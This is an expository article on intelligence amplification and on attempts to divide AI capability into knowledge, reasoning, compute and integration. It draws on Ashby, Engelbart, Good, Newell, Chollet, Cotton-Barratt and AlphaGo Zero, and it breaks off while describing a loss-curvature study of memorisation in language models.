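# Intelligence amplification and the attempt to divide general capability into knowledge, reasoning, compute and integration

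## What intelligence amplification means, and what it is to take intelligence apart

Intelligence amplification means increasing what a person, a machine, or the two together can do across many kinds of task. The idea took technical form in the 1950s, and it ranges from better writing tools to machines that design their own successors. People trying to increase such a general ability often want to know what it consists of, because parts look easier to improve than a whole. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) often informally divide it into four parts. Knowledge is stored information that bears on a task. Reasoning is deriving an answer that the system has not stored. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs. Integration is how well the parts of a system work together on one task.

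Definitions of "intelligence" differ. The reference article *General intelligence* reserves the word for a capacity to learn very many domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but *Disentangling competence and intelligence* argues that this describes competence instead. Someone who has mastered twenty trades is competent in all of them, whether or not they could learn another. "Capability" is safer for most purposes. It means what a system can do on a stated range of tasks under stated conditions, and it leaves open how the system came to be able to do it.

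### Intelligence as selection

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated intelligence as a power of appropriate selection. People have problems and want answers, he reasoned, so he asked where answers come from rather than what intelligence really is. Candidate answers are easy to produce. Ashby calculated that a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possibilities, could be encoded in 73 binary digits. He estimated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns on collision are read as binary digits, produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may also write the equation, but will write false ones just as readily. Training in mathematics makes the child more selective, producing fewer but better equations.

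Selection is measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one option out of 1,024 is a 10-bit selection, because ten halvings (to 512, then 256, and so on) leave a single option. In general, picking one of N options takes log₂ N bits. Ashby treated this logarithm as the minimum time a search needs, which a searcher achieves only if every question splits the remaining options in half. Someone who tests the 1,024 options one by one, in no particular order, needs about 512 trials on average.

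The size of a selection depends on the set it comes from as well as on the thing selected. Ashby imagined needing a plumber and knowing two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection of the same man. Ashby used "amplification" to mean only that a small selection sets off a much larger one. A gardener amplifies selection in the same way by picking a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil.

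Ashby used this two-stage picture to answer an old objection, that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select and so can never outdo the designer. He compared this to physical work. A stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases a larger store of energy, but Ashby supposed that medieval engineers, thinking of levers and pulleys, would have said that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Ashby had built a device on the stoker's principle, the Homeostat, in which four boxes of components acted on one another until four needles came to rest at the centre. The designer specified this resting condition, and the machine found settings that met it by running through a table of about 300,000 random combinations, none of which the designer had examined in advance.

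Knowledge and compute, two of the four informal ingredients, already fit this scheme. Knowledge shrinks the set before the search begins. If experience shows that the answer lies in one quarter of the 1,024 options, 256 remain and the selection falls to 8 bits. In Ashby's example, finding black squares on a board took about 3.6 trials when the squares lay at random and about 2.4 when the searcher knew which regions held them. Compute speeds up the search without shrinking the set.

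Bits are a weak measure of intelligence, though, because they count how far someone has narrowed a set of options, regardless of how hard the narrowing was. The secretary made a selection fifteen times the size of her employer's by copying a line from a directory, and nobody would call that the cleverer act. Bits also require a set of known size, and nobody knows how many options there are for a task such as writing a convincing proof.

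### A person and their tools as one system

Ashby's amplifier was a machine that takes over the selecting, whereas Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), started from the person. He argued that people who function well in a modern society already have their abilities extended in many ways, and he sorted these extensions into four classes: artifacts (physical objects, including those for handling symbols), language, methodology, and training. He treated the person and the extensions together as the system that solves problems, and called it the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

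Engelbart's central claim was that such a system's intelligence most likely comes from organisation, or "synergism", in which parts working together have an effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. A computer program that does something impressive can be broken down into statements, the statements into machine commands, the commands into circuits and the circuits into transistors, but no layer contains the intelligence. Engelbart had at first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier", but came to accept it because, on this view, a person and their tools together show more intelligence than the person alone, even though the person's native intelligence doesn't increase.

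The value of an improvement to one part therefore depends on the others. Engelbart described an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that could retype any passage the writer ran it over. Its direct effect is to save some typing, but a writer who can easily rearrange old drafts can also think in a messier order, keep more elaborate working files, and then adopt procedures that those files make possible. Engelbart also tested the effect of a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it was larger when he hurried. Anyone can check that result, but his further suggestion, that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have organised its commerce and government differently, is conjecture, though in keeping with his view. He admitted that no existing theory could predict the performance of the whole system, so he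 recommended experiments.

### Machines that improve machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how machines could amplify intelligence without people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The philosopher David Chalmers later started his own analysis in *The Singularity* from this argument.

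Good's definition guarantees the first step, since a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines. It does not determine how large each later step will be, and the sequence could level off if every generation improved on the last by a smaller margin. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling in an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). If it did, he thought the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it more likely than not that there is no ceiling, and he guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978.

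"Intelligence amplification" refers to two different projects, amplifying people and amplifying machines. Amplifying people can mean changing the person or changing their surroundings. The reading list *Intelligence augmentation* (1995) includes memory training, Montessori schools, machines in Ashby's manner, drugs and genetic alteration, with a note that drugs do not seem to work yet. Amplifying machines means changing the machine itself. A designer can often come close to doubling a machine's memory, leaving everything else unchanged and repeating the same test, which no teacher can do with a pupil. This is one reason the hope of finding separate ingredients of intelligence is stronger for AI than it ever was for people. The projects also overlap. Good expected the best intellectual work before ultraintelligence to come from people and machines working in very close partnership, with the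 machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. AI safety researchers also use "amplification" in a narrower sense. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses "capability amplification" to mean enhancing an overseer, human or AI, to handle tasks too complex for a single overseer.

### The terms for present-day systems

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical function, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a piece of text and returns an output such as the likely next word. The numbers inside the function are its parameters, and large models have many billions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples or tasks and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce an answer, normally without changing the parameters. A chain of thought is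 intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model also does more computation when the chain is longer. A harness is the software around a model that gives it context, runs its tools and manages its memory. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

Suppose a benchmark asks how many days lie between 3 March and 19 November. The model's parameters store the lengths of the months, and the model can add them up in a chain of thought. A harness can instead pass the question to a calendar program. The scoring rule checks only whether the answer is 261, so a system that answers 262 gets the same score whether it stored a wrong length for June, made a mistake in the addition, or misread the calendar program's output.

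### Four ways of dividing intelligence

A decomposition describes general capability as the product of several named components. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), Engelbart wrote that such a framework should identify the important factors in a system, the relationships among them, and the kinds of change likely to improve performance. People have divided intelligence according to at least four principles, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

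One way to divide intelligence is by the resources that go into a system. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* lists training compute, inference compute, training data, inference data and memory among the things a developer can scale up. Resources are comparatively easy to count, but two developers can use the same amount and get systems of different quality.

A division by abilities sorts performance by the kind of task. Psychology's leading example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies to AI. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities (such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed) in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

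An engineer is more likely to divide intelligence into the parts of a mechanism. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a design with separate modules for reasoning, purpose and knowledge, so that a builder could change the body of knowledge without modifying the reasoning engine. The proposal starts from the premise that current architectures entangle the three, and it offers no evidence that existing models can be divided this way.

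The last kind of division is statistical. A researcher collects many systems' scores on many tests and looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that scores on eight benchmarks all correlate positively with one another, and that one dimension accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in a core set of five, with smaller clusters beneath it.

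These divisions need not agree. In that last analysis, once the dominant dimension is removed, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) groups with a programming benchmark, while a benchmark of harder mathematics (MATH) groups with one of difficult science questions. A list of abilities would have put the two mathematics tests together. Divisions by mechanism and by ability can also differ. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval because they are different processes, and notes that the split is not based on the factor structure of the psychological theory.

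The four-part list draws on several of these principles. Knowledge and reasoning resemble abilities, compute is a resource, and integration is close to what Engelbart called organisation. Comparisons between such different kinds of thing can be misleading. For example, training compute is one of the resources developers use to get knowledge into a model, so asking whether knowledge or compute contributed more to a result wrongly treats them as separate contributions.

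The list has no canonical source and is best treated as an informal collection of older distinctions. It most closely resembles the split between knowledge and the capacity to think things through, which Owen Cotton-Barratt adapts from psychology in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*. Other informal lists differ. *Another Framework for General Intelligence* puts a knowledge base, reasoning, prediction and learning at the core and agency in a second category. *The Different Components of Intelligence* begins with memorization and knowledge, and its author calls most of the piece "not very scientific" and invites readers to suggest missing components.

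### What makes a decomposition formal

A formal decomposition has variables, a unit for each, and a rule that combines their values into a value for the whole. For example, using Ashby's bits, if the 1,024 options are arranged in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, choosing a cell consists only of choosing its row and its column. Each of these is a 5-bit selection, and the rule is addition, so choosing a cell is a 10-bit selection.

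The four-part list names its components but, unlike the grid, does not define them as variables. Compute can be measured in arithmetic operations, but knowledge, reasoning and integration have no agreed units, and there is no rule for how much general capability changes when one of them rises by a given amount. An informal list can still be useful, as a doctor's "diet, sleep and exercise" is, but it cannot support a claim such as "reasoning accounts for 40 per cent of the gain". Whether a more precise version could support such claims depends on four tests: whether each component can vary alone, whether each can be measured alone, whether there is a rule for combining them, and whether the list is complete.

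On varying alone, Ashby left a precise criterion. Write the rate of change of every variable in a system as a function of all the variables:

dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ)

The derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ then form a table showing which variables influence which. The variables can be sorted into two groups, P and Q. If Q has no influence on P, one block of the table contains only zeros, and Ashby called the system reducible. If neither group influences the other, two blocks contain only zeros, the system is completely reducible, and an investigator can study P and Q separately. Ashby was describing the problem to be solved, such as an economy, but the criterion can also be applied to the mind that solves it. With his typewriter example, Engelbart in effect claimed that these blocks contain nonzero entries for a person with tools.

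Good suggested a way to vary one ingredient while holding another steady. A chess program can beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, but Good thought such a victory hollow. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions. This makes stored openings useless but leaves the general principles of play unchanged. The program's remaining strength may still depend a good deal on other stored knowledge, such as knowledge of endgames, so shuffling isolates the contribution of memorised openings, not of knowledge in general.

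Components can be independent even when they can't be measured one at a time. Suppose a lock has two dials with 32 positions each. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief needs at most 64 trials. If the lock stays silent until both dials are right, the thief may need all 1,024. The dials turn independently in both cases, but the thief can check them separately only if each one clicks. Ashby made the same comparison for a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Checking the components separately takes 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one test a second. Checking them only in combination takes 10²⁰⁰⁰ tests, which would last 10¹⁹⁸⁸ seconds even at a million tests every microsecond. The calendar question above is like the silent lock, as are most benchmark questions that require both a fact and an inference.

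The choice of combination rule can matter as much as the measurements. A system that scores 90 out of 100 for knowledge and 10 for reasoning gets 50 under the ordinary average, 30 under the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together), and 10 if the weakest part sets the limit. The rules differ in how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which the four-part list does not specify. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses an adjustable exponent to vary the rule and compares the results across a range of settings.

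The list is incomplete if a system can improve while every component on it stays the same. One rival list includes learning and agency, which the four components may not cover. A defender could reply that learning is a way of gaining knowledge, and that agency belongs under integration because it depends on how well the parts work together. The second reply is too easy if integration covers whatever the other three components leave unexplained. No evidence could then show that the list is incomplete, and "poor integration" would just mean that a system did worse than its knowledge, reasoning and compute would lead one to expect.

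## Knowledge and reasoning: what each is and where one ends

Knowledge and reasoning are easy to tell apart in simple cases. Someone who has learned the multiplication tables can recall that seven eights are 56, while someone who hasn't can work it out by adding. Owen Cotton-Barratt classes riding a bicycle and very fast chess as mainly acquired knowledge, and slow chess, proving new theorems and designing a bicycle from first principles as more a matter of thinking. But a mathematician who proves a new theorem uses concepts and results that other people established, and would get much less done by rederiving them each time. Cotton-Barratt admits that it is difficult to separate the two with clean definitions, because thinking depends on stored concepts and rules of thumb.

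A definition still has to draw the boundary between knowledge and reasoning somewhere. It can separate quick answers from slow ones, having information from using it, or what a learner receives from what the learner works out from it. The choice changes which systems count as intelligent.

### What thinking adds to performance

In March 2025 Cotton-Barratt proposed definitions for AI systems, where he thought slightly more precision was possible. Crystallized knowledge is any data object that encodes information relevant to the task, such as a trained neural network or a dataset that the system consults while it works. Capacity for thought is the compute available for thinking, together with the algorithms that determine how the system uses it. Crystallized intelligence is the performance a system can reach with only a small capacity for thought, such as a single pass through a network. Fluid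 intelligence is the improvement over that baseline when the system uses its full capacity.

Write P(K, t) for the performance of a system that has knowledge K and does an amount of thinking t. Then:

crystallized intelligence = P(K, small)

fluid intelligence = P(K, full) − P(K, small)

The two add up to the system's total performance, so this definition, unlike the four-part list, includes a rule for combining its parts. But the sum is true by construction and would hold for any two amounts of thinking, so it is not evidence that knowledge and reasoning are independent. K appears in both lines, so "fluid intelligence" here means the value of thinking to a system that already knows certain things.

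### Subtracting the network from AlphaGo Zero

Go programs let us do this subtraction with real numbers. AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its two parts in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then explores continuations, one simulation at a time. At each branch, it adds a bonus to each move's average evaluation from earlier simulations and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is larger for moves the network rates as more probable, and it shrinks as the search revisits them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the search updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, the program chooses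 its real move according to how often the search visited each option.

Silver and colleagues entered the full program in a tournament, with five seconds of thinking time per move. They also entered a player that used the network alone and always chose its most probable move. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning, the network alone reached 3,055 and the full program reached 5,185.

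5,185 − 3,055 = 2,130

On Cotton-Barratt's definition, 3,055 is the crystallized part and 2,130 is the fluid part. A lead of 2,130 points implies odds of more than a hundred thousand to one, though that figure is calculated from the rating scale, not from observed games. The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search to defeat the European champion in 2015 and rated 3,144 in the same tournament, 89 points higher.

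The difference of 2,130 Elo points is meaningful, but it can't be used to say that reasoning supplies 41 per cent of AlphaGo Zero's strength, because the Elo scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction about who beats whom unchanged, but would lower reasoning's share to 34 per cent.

The 2,130-point difference also depends on the network, so it does not measure the search procedure by itself. The same search would add nothing to a network that already assigned probability 1 to the best move in every position. It would also add little to a network that rated all moves and all positions equally, because its only guidance would come from simulations that happened to reach the end of a game, and few would do so in five seconds from an early position.

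An experiment with four networks supports the same conclusion. Silver and colleagues trained them on one fixed set of games and gave them all AlphaGo Zero's search. A newer type of network raised the rating by over 600 points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions raised it by about another 600. A better network therefore makes a player that uses search stronger. But all the ratings are for players with search, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a higher baseline without search and how much from a larger increment from search. The merged network also took less compute to run, which explains part of its advantage, so knowledge wasn't the only thing that varied.

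Under Ashby's criterion for separate parts, AlphaGo Zero is reducible while it plays, because the network influences the search but the search doesn't change the network's parameters. During training, influence runs in both directions because the training algorithm adjusts the network to match the search's choices. This begins the loop by which thinking produces knowledge, since a move that once took hundreds of simulations to find can later come from a single pass through the network.

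The subtraction also requires choosing what counts as "small" and what counts as "full". In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, while the tournament allowed five seconds. A different time limit would have changed the value for fluid intelligence. How far extra search can replace stored knowledge is a question about compute. At the "small" end, one pass through the final network still goes through 40 blocks of layers in sequence. Calling this recall assumes that nothing like reasoning happens inside the pass, and only laboratory tests on the model's internals can check that.

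### Having knowledge and using it

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, defined knowledge without reference to thinking time. He noted that AI researchers used "representation" almost technically, for data structures and the operations on them, but used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. He proposed a level of description above that of programs, where an agent has goals, a set of actions and a body of knowledge, and follows a single law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" that lets an observer compute its behaviour from this principle.

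People routinely predict what others will do from what they know and intend. If a friend knows where a restaurant is and has said she will come, you expect her to arrive, and you don't need a theory of her memory to do so. On Newell's account, her head contains some physical system that enables her to act as if she had this knowledge, but the knowledge itself isn't an object inside her head.

One reason Newell gave for this odd conclusion is that no finite list could contain everything a capable agent knows. A chess player looking at a board can tell whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it can do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on, with no limit an observer could state in advance. A table of all such facts would have to be infinite. The player produces them when needed, from a finite structure and processes that operate on it. Newell summarised this as "Representation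 = Knowledge + Access", and stressed that access takes computation.

The phrase "the system knows it" tends to blur the difference between stored knowledge and usable knowledge. One of Newell's examples of this difference is the mutilated chessboard. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. Someone who thinks about ways of laying the dominoes faces far too many arrangements to check, but someone who thinks about colours can see at once that the task is impossible. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, while every domino covers one of each. Both people have all the facts they need, but only the second has them in a form that makes the answer easy to reach.

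Programmers use this distinction in practice. When they say that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it doesn't know the rule about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of processing by the existing program on its existing data would find the right move. If enough processing would find it, the program already has the knowledge, even if extracting it would take too long to be useful. Newell also used the distinction to classify research. The medical program MYCIN mainly contributed knowledge, since it captured what experts knew and processed it by well-understood methods. A new procedure that greatly improved a backgammon program mainly contributed processing, since it added nothing to what anyone knew about backgammon.

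*The Knowledge Level* is about knowledge, and Newell defined intelligence in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) as how fully a system uses what it knows. A doctor who misses a diagnosis is ignorant if nobody has discovered the disease yet, but falls short in intelligence if she has learned every relevant symptom and fails to connect them.

If a system knows whatever enough processing could derive, then anyone who has learned a set of axioms knows every theorem that follows from them, which no human does. Philosophers had rejected similar accounts of knowledge for this reason. Newell accepted this consequence but replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation, and often a poor one. It correctly predicts that people can find the bedroom in their own house, but it is bad at predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He thought that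 where it fails, one has to describe the actual processing. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird later did this for Soar, a general design for intelligent programs, in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*. They concluded that Soar handled knowledge of how to do things adequately, but that significant questions remained about its knowledge of facts and past events, mainly because everything it learned had to come through a single learning mechanism.

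A second difficulty is that if an observer ascribes to a system only the knowledge that explains its behaviour, the system will never appear to leave any knowledge unused, and even a thermostat will count as perfectly intelligent. To find a shortfall, the observer must establish what the system knows in some other way, for instance by inspecting its data or by seeing it use the same fact on another occasion. Newell's measure of intelligence is therefore no more reliable than this independent evidence.

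On Newell's definition, training added no knowledge of Go to AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind (2017) described the program as starting from "a neural network that knows nothing about the game of Go", but the program had the rules from the start, and the rules determine which moves are best. With unlimited processing, it could have worked those moves out. On this definition, both the 3,055 points and the 2,130 come from better use of knowledge the program already had.

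### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill of any kind, because a developer can give a program skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

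Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its priors, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalize. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Several of the terms rely on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Here the output is the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

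- The tasks form the scope, and there is no intelligence without one. For human-like intelligence, Chollet uses tasks that matter to people.
- Value is a subjective weight that states how much success at a task is worth, and it puts different scoring systems on a common scale.
- Skill is the level of performance required to count as solving the task.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is still missing after one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It runs from 0 to 1.
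- Priors are the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains, also from 0 to 1.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training, measured against the length of the same solution. A slow learner who needs a lesson repeated is charged for the repetitions.

The full formula also weights each course of training by its probability, so a system that masters a task only half the time gets less credit.

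Generalization difficulty, the least intuitive term, measures how much a task requires a learner to make up for relevant information that the shortest summary of its training data leaves out. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. If the training examples are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true, the shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because it keeps information that the shortest rule discarded.

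Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same task, with value and skill both set to 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent, even though both are equally skilled at the task.

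Knowledge therefore has a different role in each definition. For Cotton-Barratt it is one source of intelligence, and for Newell it is the standard for judging how a system uses what it knows. In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge is in the denominator, so it lowers the system's score. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) restates the formula as speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, includes the reasonable objection that although efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, the everyday notion is probably too broad to reduce to it.

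The boundary problem also arises in the term for priors. Chollet wants to count innate knowledge about the world against a system, but not innate learning strategies, because those strategies are the intelligence he is trying to measure. He concedes that the distinction is subjective, since knowledge also helps with learning. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions, for example, could go in either category. Anyone applying the formula would also need an approximation, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet considers it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

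Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and counts a trained network with fixed parameters as a skill program. AlphaGo Zero's search during play is also part of the skill program, so the network's 3,055 Elo points and the 2,130 added by search are both skill. Only the training procedure, which produced the final player from 29 million games of self-play, could count as intelligence. Even that procedure would score low under Chollet's formula, taken literally. The formula sets no limit on running time, and a very short program can play perfect Go by trying every continuation, though this would take impractically long. AlphaGo Zero starts with the rules, which make up most of such a program, so its priors are high and little generalization remains. Chollet mentions that computational efficiency could be added to the definition, but leaves it out.

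### Four hard cases

The definitions can be compared on four cases where intuition gives no clear answer: a machine with a stored reply to everything, a student who has memorised a method of proof, a model given a whole book in its context window (the text it can take as input at one time), and a genius who knows only what people knew in AD 600.

| Case | Cotton-Barratt | Newell | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
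| Lookup table | All crystallized intelligence, no fluid | Fully intelligent within the table's range | No intelligence |
| Memorised proof method | Crystallized or fluid, depending on how long it takes to apply | A gain in knowledge or in intelligence, depending on whether methods count as knowledge | Counts against the student, unless it is a strategy for learning |
| Book in the context window | Crystallized knowledge, if reading isn't thinking | Knowledge, including everything that follows from the book | Experience, or merely a long question |
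| Genius of AD 600 | Low crystallized, high fluid on suitable tasks | Highly intelligent and ignorant | Highly intelligent, if it learns fast |

The lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine containing every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far and types the next line. It converses as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he used the example to support "psychologism", the view that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because of how they process information. He was arguing against defining intelligence by behaviour, and in a later text he gave Turing's imitation test as an especially influential example of that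 approach.

On Cotton-Barratt's definition, the machine has a great deal of crystallized intelligence but no fluid intelligence, because further thinking would not improve its replies. This fits Block's view that something is missing, but only if finding the right entry doesn't count as thinking. If an hour of typing comes to 10,000 characters drawn from 30 symbols, there are at most 30¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. Someone could find the right one in a sorted table with only about 49,000 halvings, but would never finish if they checked the entries one by one.

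Newell's definitions lead to the opposite verdict from Block's. They don't depend on internal processing, and an observer could predict the machine's replies by ascribing to it the knowledge of a well-informed person. The machine uses all of that knowledge. The definitions do need a stipulation about range, because the machine can't reply after the hour is up. Newell accepted that agents with finite knowledge could exist, but thought they would be extraordinarily limited.

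Chollet treats the machine as an extreme case of a chatbot whose programmer has written an answer to each possible question. Such a program contains the results of its programmer's thinking, and is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone writes a proof. Because the solution is present from the beginning, the formula gives a generalization difficulty of zero and therefore a score of zero. This result depends on drawing the boundary around the machine alone. If the system includes the people who wrote the table, it can handle new situations, because those people can.

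A student memorises the method from the chessboard problem, "colour the squares and count", and a week later uses it to prove that a 10-by-10 board without two opposite corners can't be covered by dominoes either. On Cotton-Barratt's definition, this success counts as fluid intelligence if the student needs a minute of work to get from the method to the answer, even though somebody else supplied the clever idea. With enough practice, the student will see the answer immediately, and the same success will count as crystallized intelligence. The classification therefore depends on the time limit, and nothing about the task determines what that limit should be.

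Newell's account can treat the lesson as a gain in either intelligence or knowledge. The method follows from facts the student already had about dominoes and boards, so on a strict reading it adds no knowledge and only improves access to it. Memorising the method would then make the student more intelligent, which is counterintuitive. But Newell also listed useful methods among the things an agent can know about a goal, which would make the lesson a gain in knowledge. Chollet's formula counts the lesson against the student, as experience if it was part of the training for this task or as a prior if it came before, and gives credit only for adapting the method to the new board. But a method general enough to help with learning many kinds of mathematics looks more like the learning strategies he counts as intelligence.

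Cotton-Barratt's definitions are ambiguous for a long book, although the book looks like the easiest of the four cases because he calls books artefacts of pure crystallized knowledge. He describes a small capacity for thought both as little compute and as a single pass through a network, and a long book can meet the second description without meeting the first. A model that reads 100,000 words and then answers in one word has written no chain of thought, but it has done roughly as much arithmetic as it would to write one of that length. Whether the answer counts as quick or slow depends on whether reading counts as thinking.

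Newell treats a book on its own as only half of a representation, because it has no means of access. Together with a model that can read, it provides knowledge of everything that follows from its contents, and a model that overlooks the relevant page shows a lack of intelligence. But an observer can credit the model only with knowledge that the observer can get out of the book, so an expert will expect more from the model than a layman would and will judge the same mistake more harshly.

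Chollet's formula counts the book's relevant and novel information against the model, but not the book's length, so adding 500 pages about gardening barely changes the result for a question about chemistry. This assumes the model is learning from the book. If we instead treat the model as a finished skill program with fixed parameters, the book is just part of a long question, and no learning takes place.

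The genius, Cotton-Barratt's own example, is an imagined AI system that would outdo every human on a broad range of cognitive tests, with an IQ of perhaps 300 if that number means anything, but whose knowledge of the world stops at about AD 600. He contrasts it with a system that thinks about as well as recent language models and has learned from the records of a civilisation centuries ahead of ours. He regards both as unrealistic but conceivable, and they illustrate the distinction clearly. Under his definitions, however, whether the genius has high fluid intelligence depends on which tasks are chosen. Thinking improves its performance enormously on abstract puzzles. But it may think for a year about which antibiotic suits a particular infection and do no better than at the start, because the answer depends on observations that nobody had made by then.

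On Newell's account, the genius is as intelligent as a system can be if it uses everything it knows, and it fails with the antibiotic only because of ignorance. But it knows more than the date suggests. Euclid's axioms were about nine centuries old in AD 600, so in Newell's sense the genius knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that mathematicians proved long afterwards. The knowledge it lacks is mostly about the physical world.

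For Chollet, what matters is how much teaching the genius would need, not whether it already knows modern science. Cotton-Barratt allows for two versions of the genius, one that is reset after every session and one that stores what it works out and builds on it. The version with memory could learn chemistry and then medicine, and would score very highly if it needed little instruction. The version without memory can score only on what it learns within a session, so its intelligence on Chollet's definition depends on how long someone lets the session last.

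## Experiments that try to separate knowledge from reasoning inside a model

Researchers can't settle by definition whether a single pass through a network is pure recall, so some have damaged trained models to see which abilities fail. Others have varied a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, or traced its answers back to documents in its training data. Most of this work is on language models, where the question is whether recalling a fact and working out an answer depend on different parts of the network.

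### What damage can show

Neuropsychologists use the same approach with people who have brain injuries. If an injury leaves a patient unable to recall facts but still able to solve puzzles, a pattern called a single dissociation, this suggests that recall and puzzle-solving use separate systems. A simpler possible explanation is that both draw on one resource and recall needs more of it, so an injury that reduces the resource can prevent recall while leaving enough for solving puzzles.

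In a double dissociation, one patient can solve puzzles but can't recall facts, and another can recall facts but can't solve puzzles. If both abilities depended on a single resource, and having more of it never made either ability worse, the patient who lost more of it would fail at everything the other patient fails at. Each patient can still do what the other can't, so a single resource of this kind can't explain both patients.

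Even if an experiment finds a double dissociation, the two systems may share most of their parts, and "knowledge" and "reasoning" may be the wrong names for what separates them. An ability is called "spared" when the experimenter found no drop in it, which is weak evidence that it is intact if the test was short.

### Removing the weights behind memorised text

The best-documented damage experiment on a language model is in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Because its training data is public, they could find passages that it had learned to recite word for word.

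The method relies on the curvature of the loss, the number that measures how badly a model predicts text. A direction is a way of changing many parameters together in fixed proportions, and its curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move along it. A direction that supports only one memorised passage has high curvature for that passage and almost none for other text, so its average curvature is low. Over 1,000 passages, a curvature of 100 on just one averages about 0.1, while a curvature of 1 on every passage averages 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore a good place to look for memorised material.

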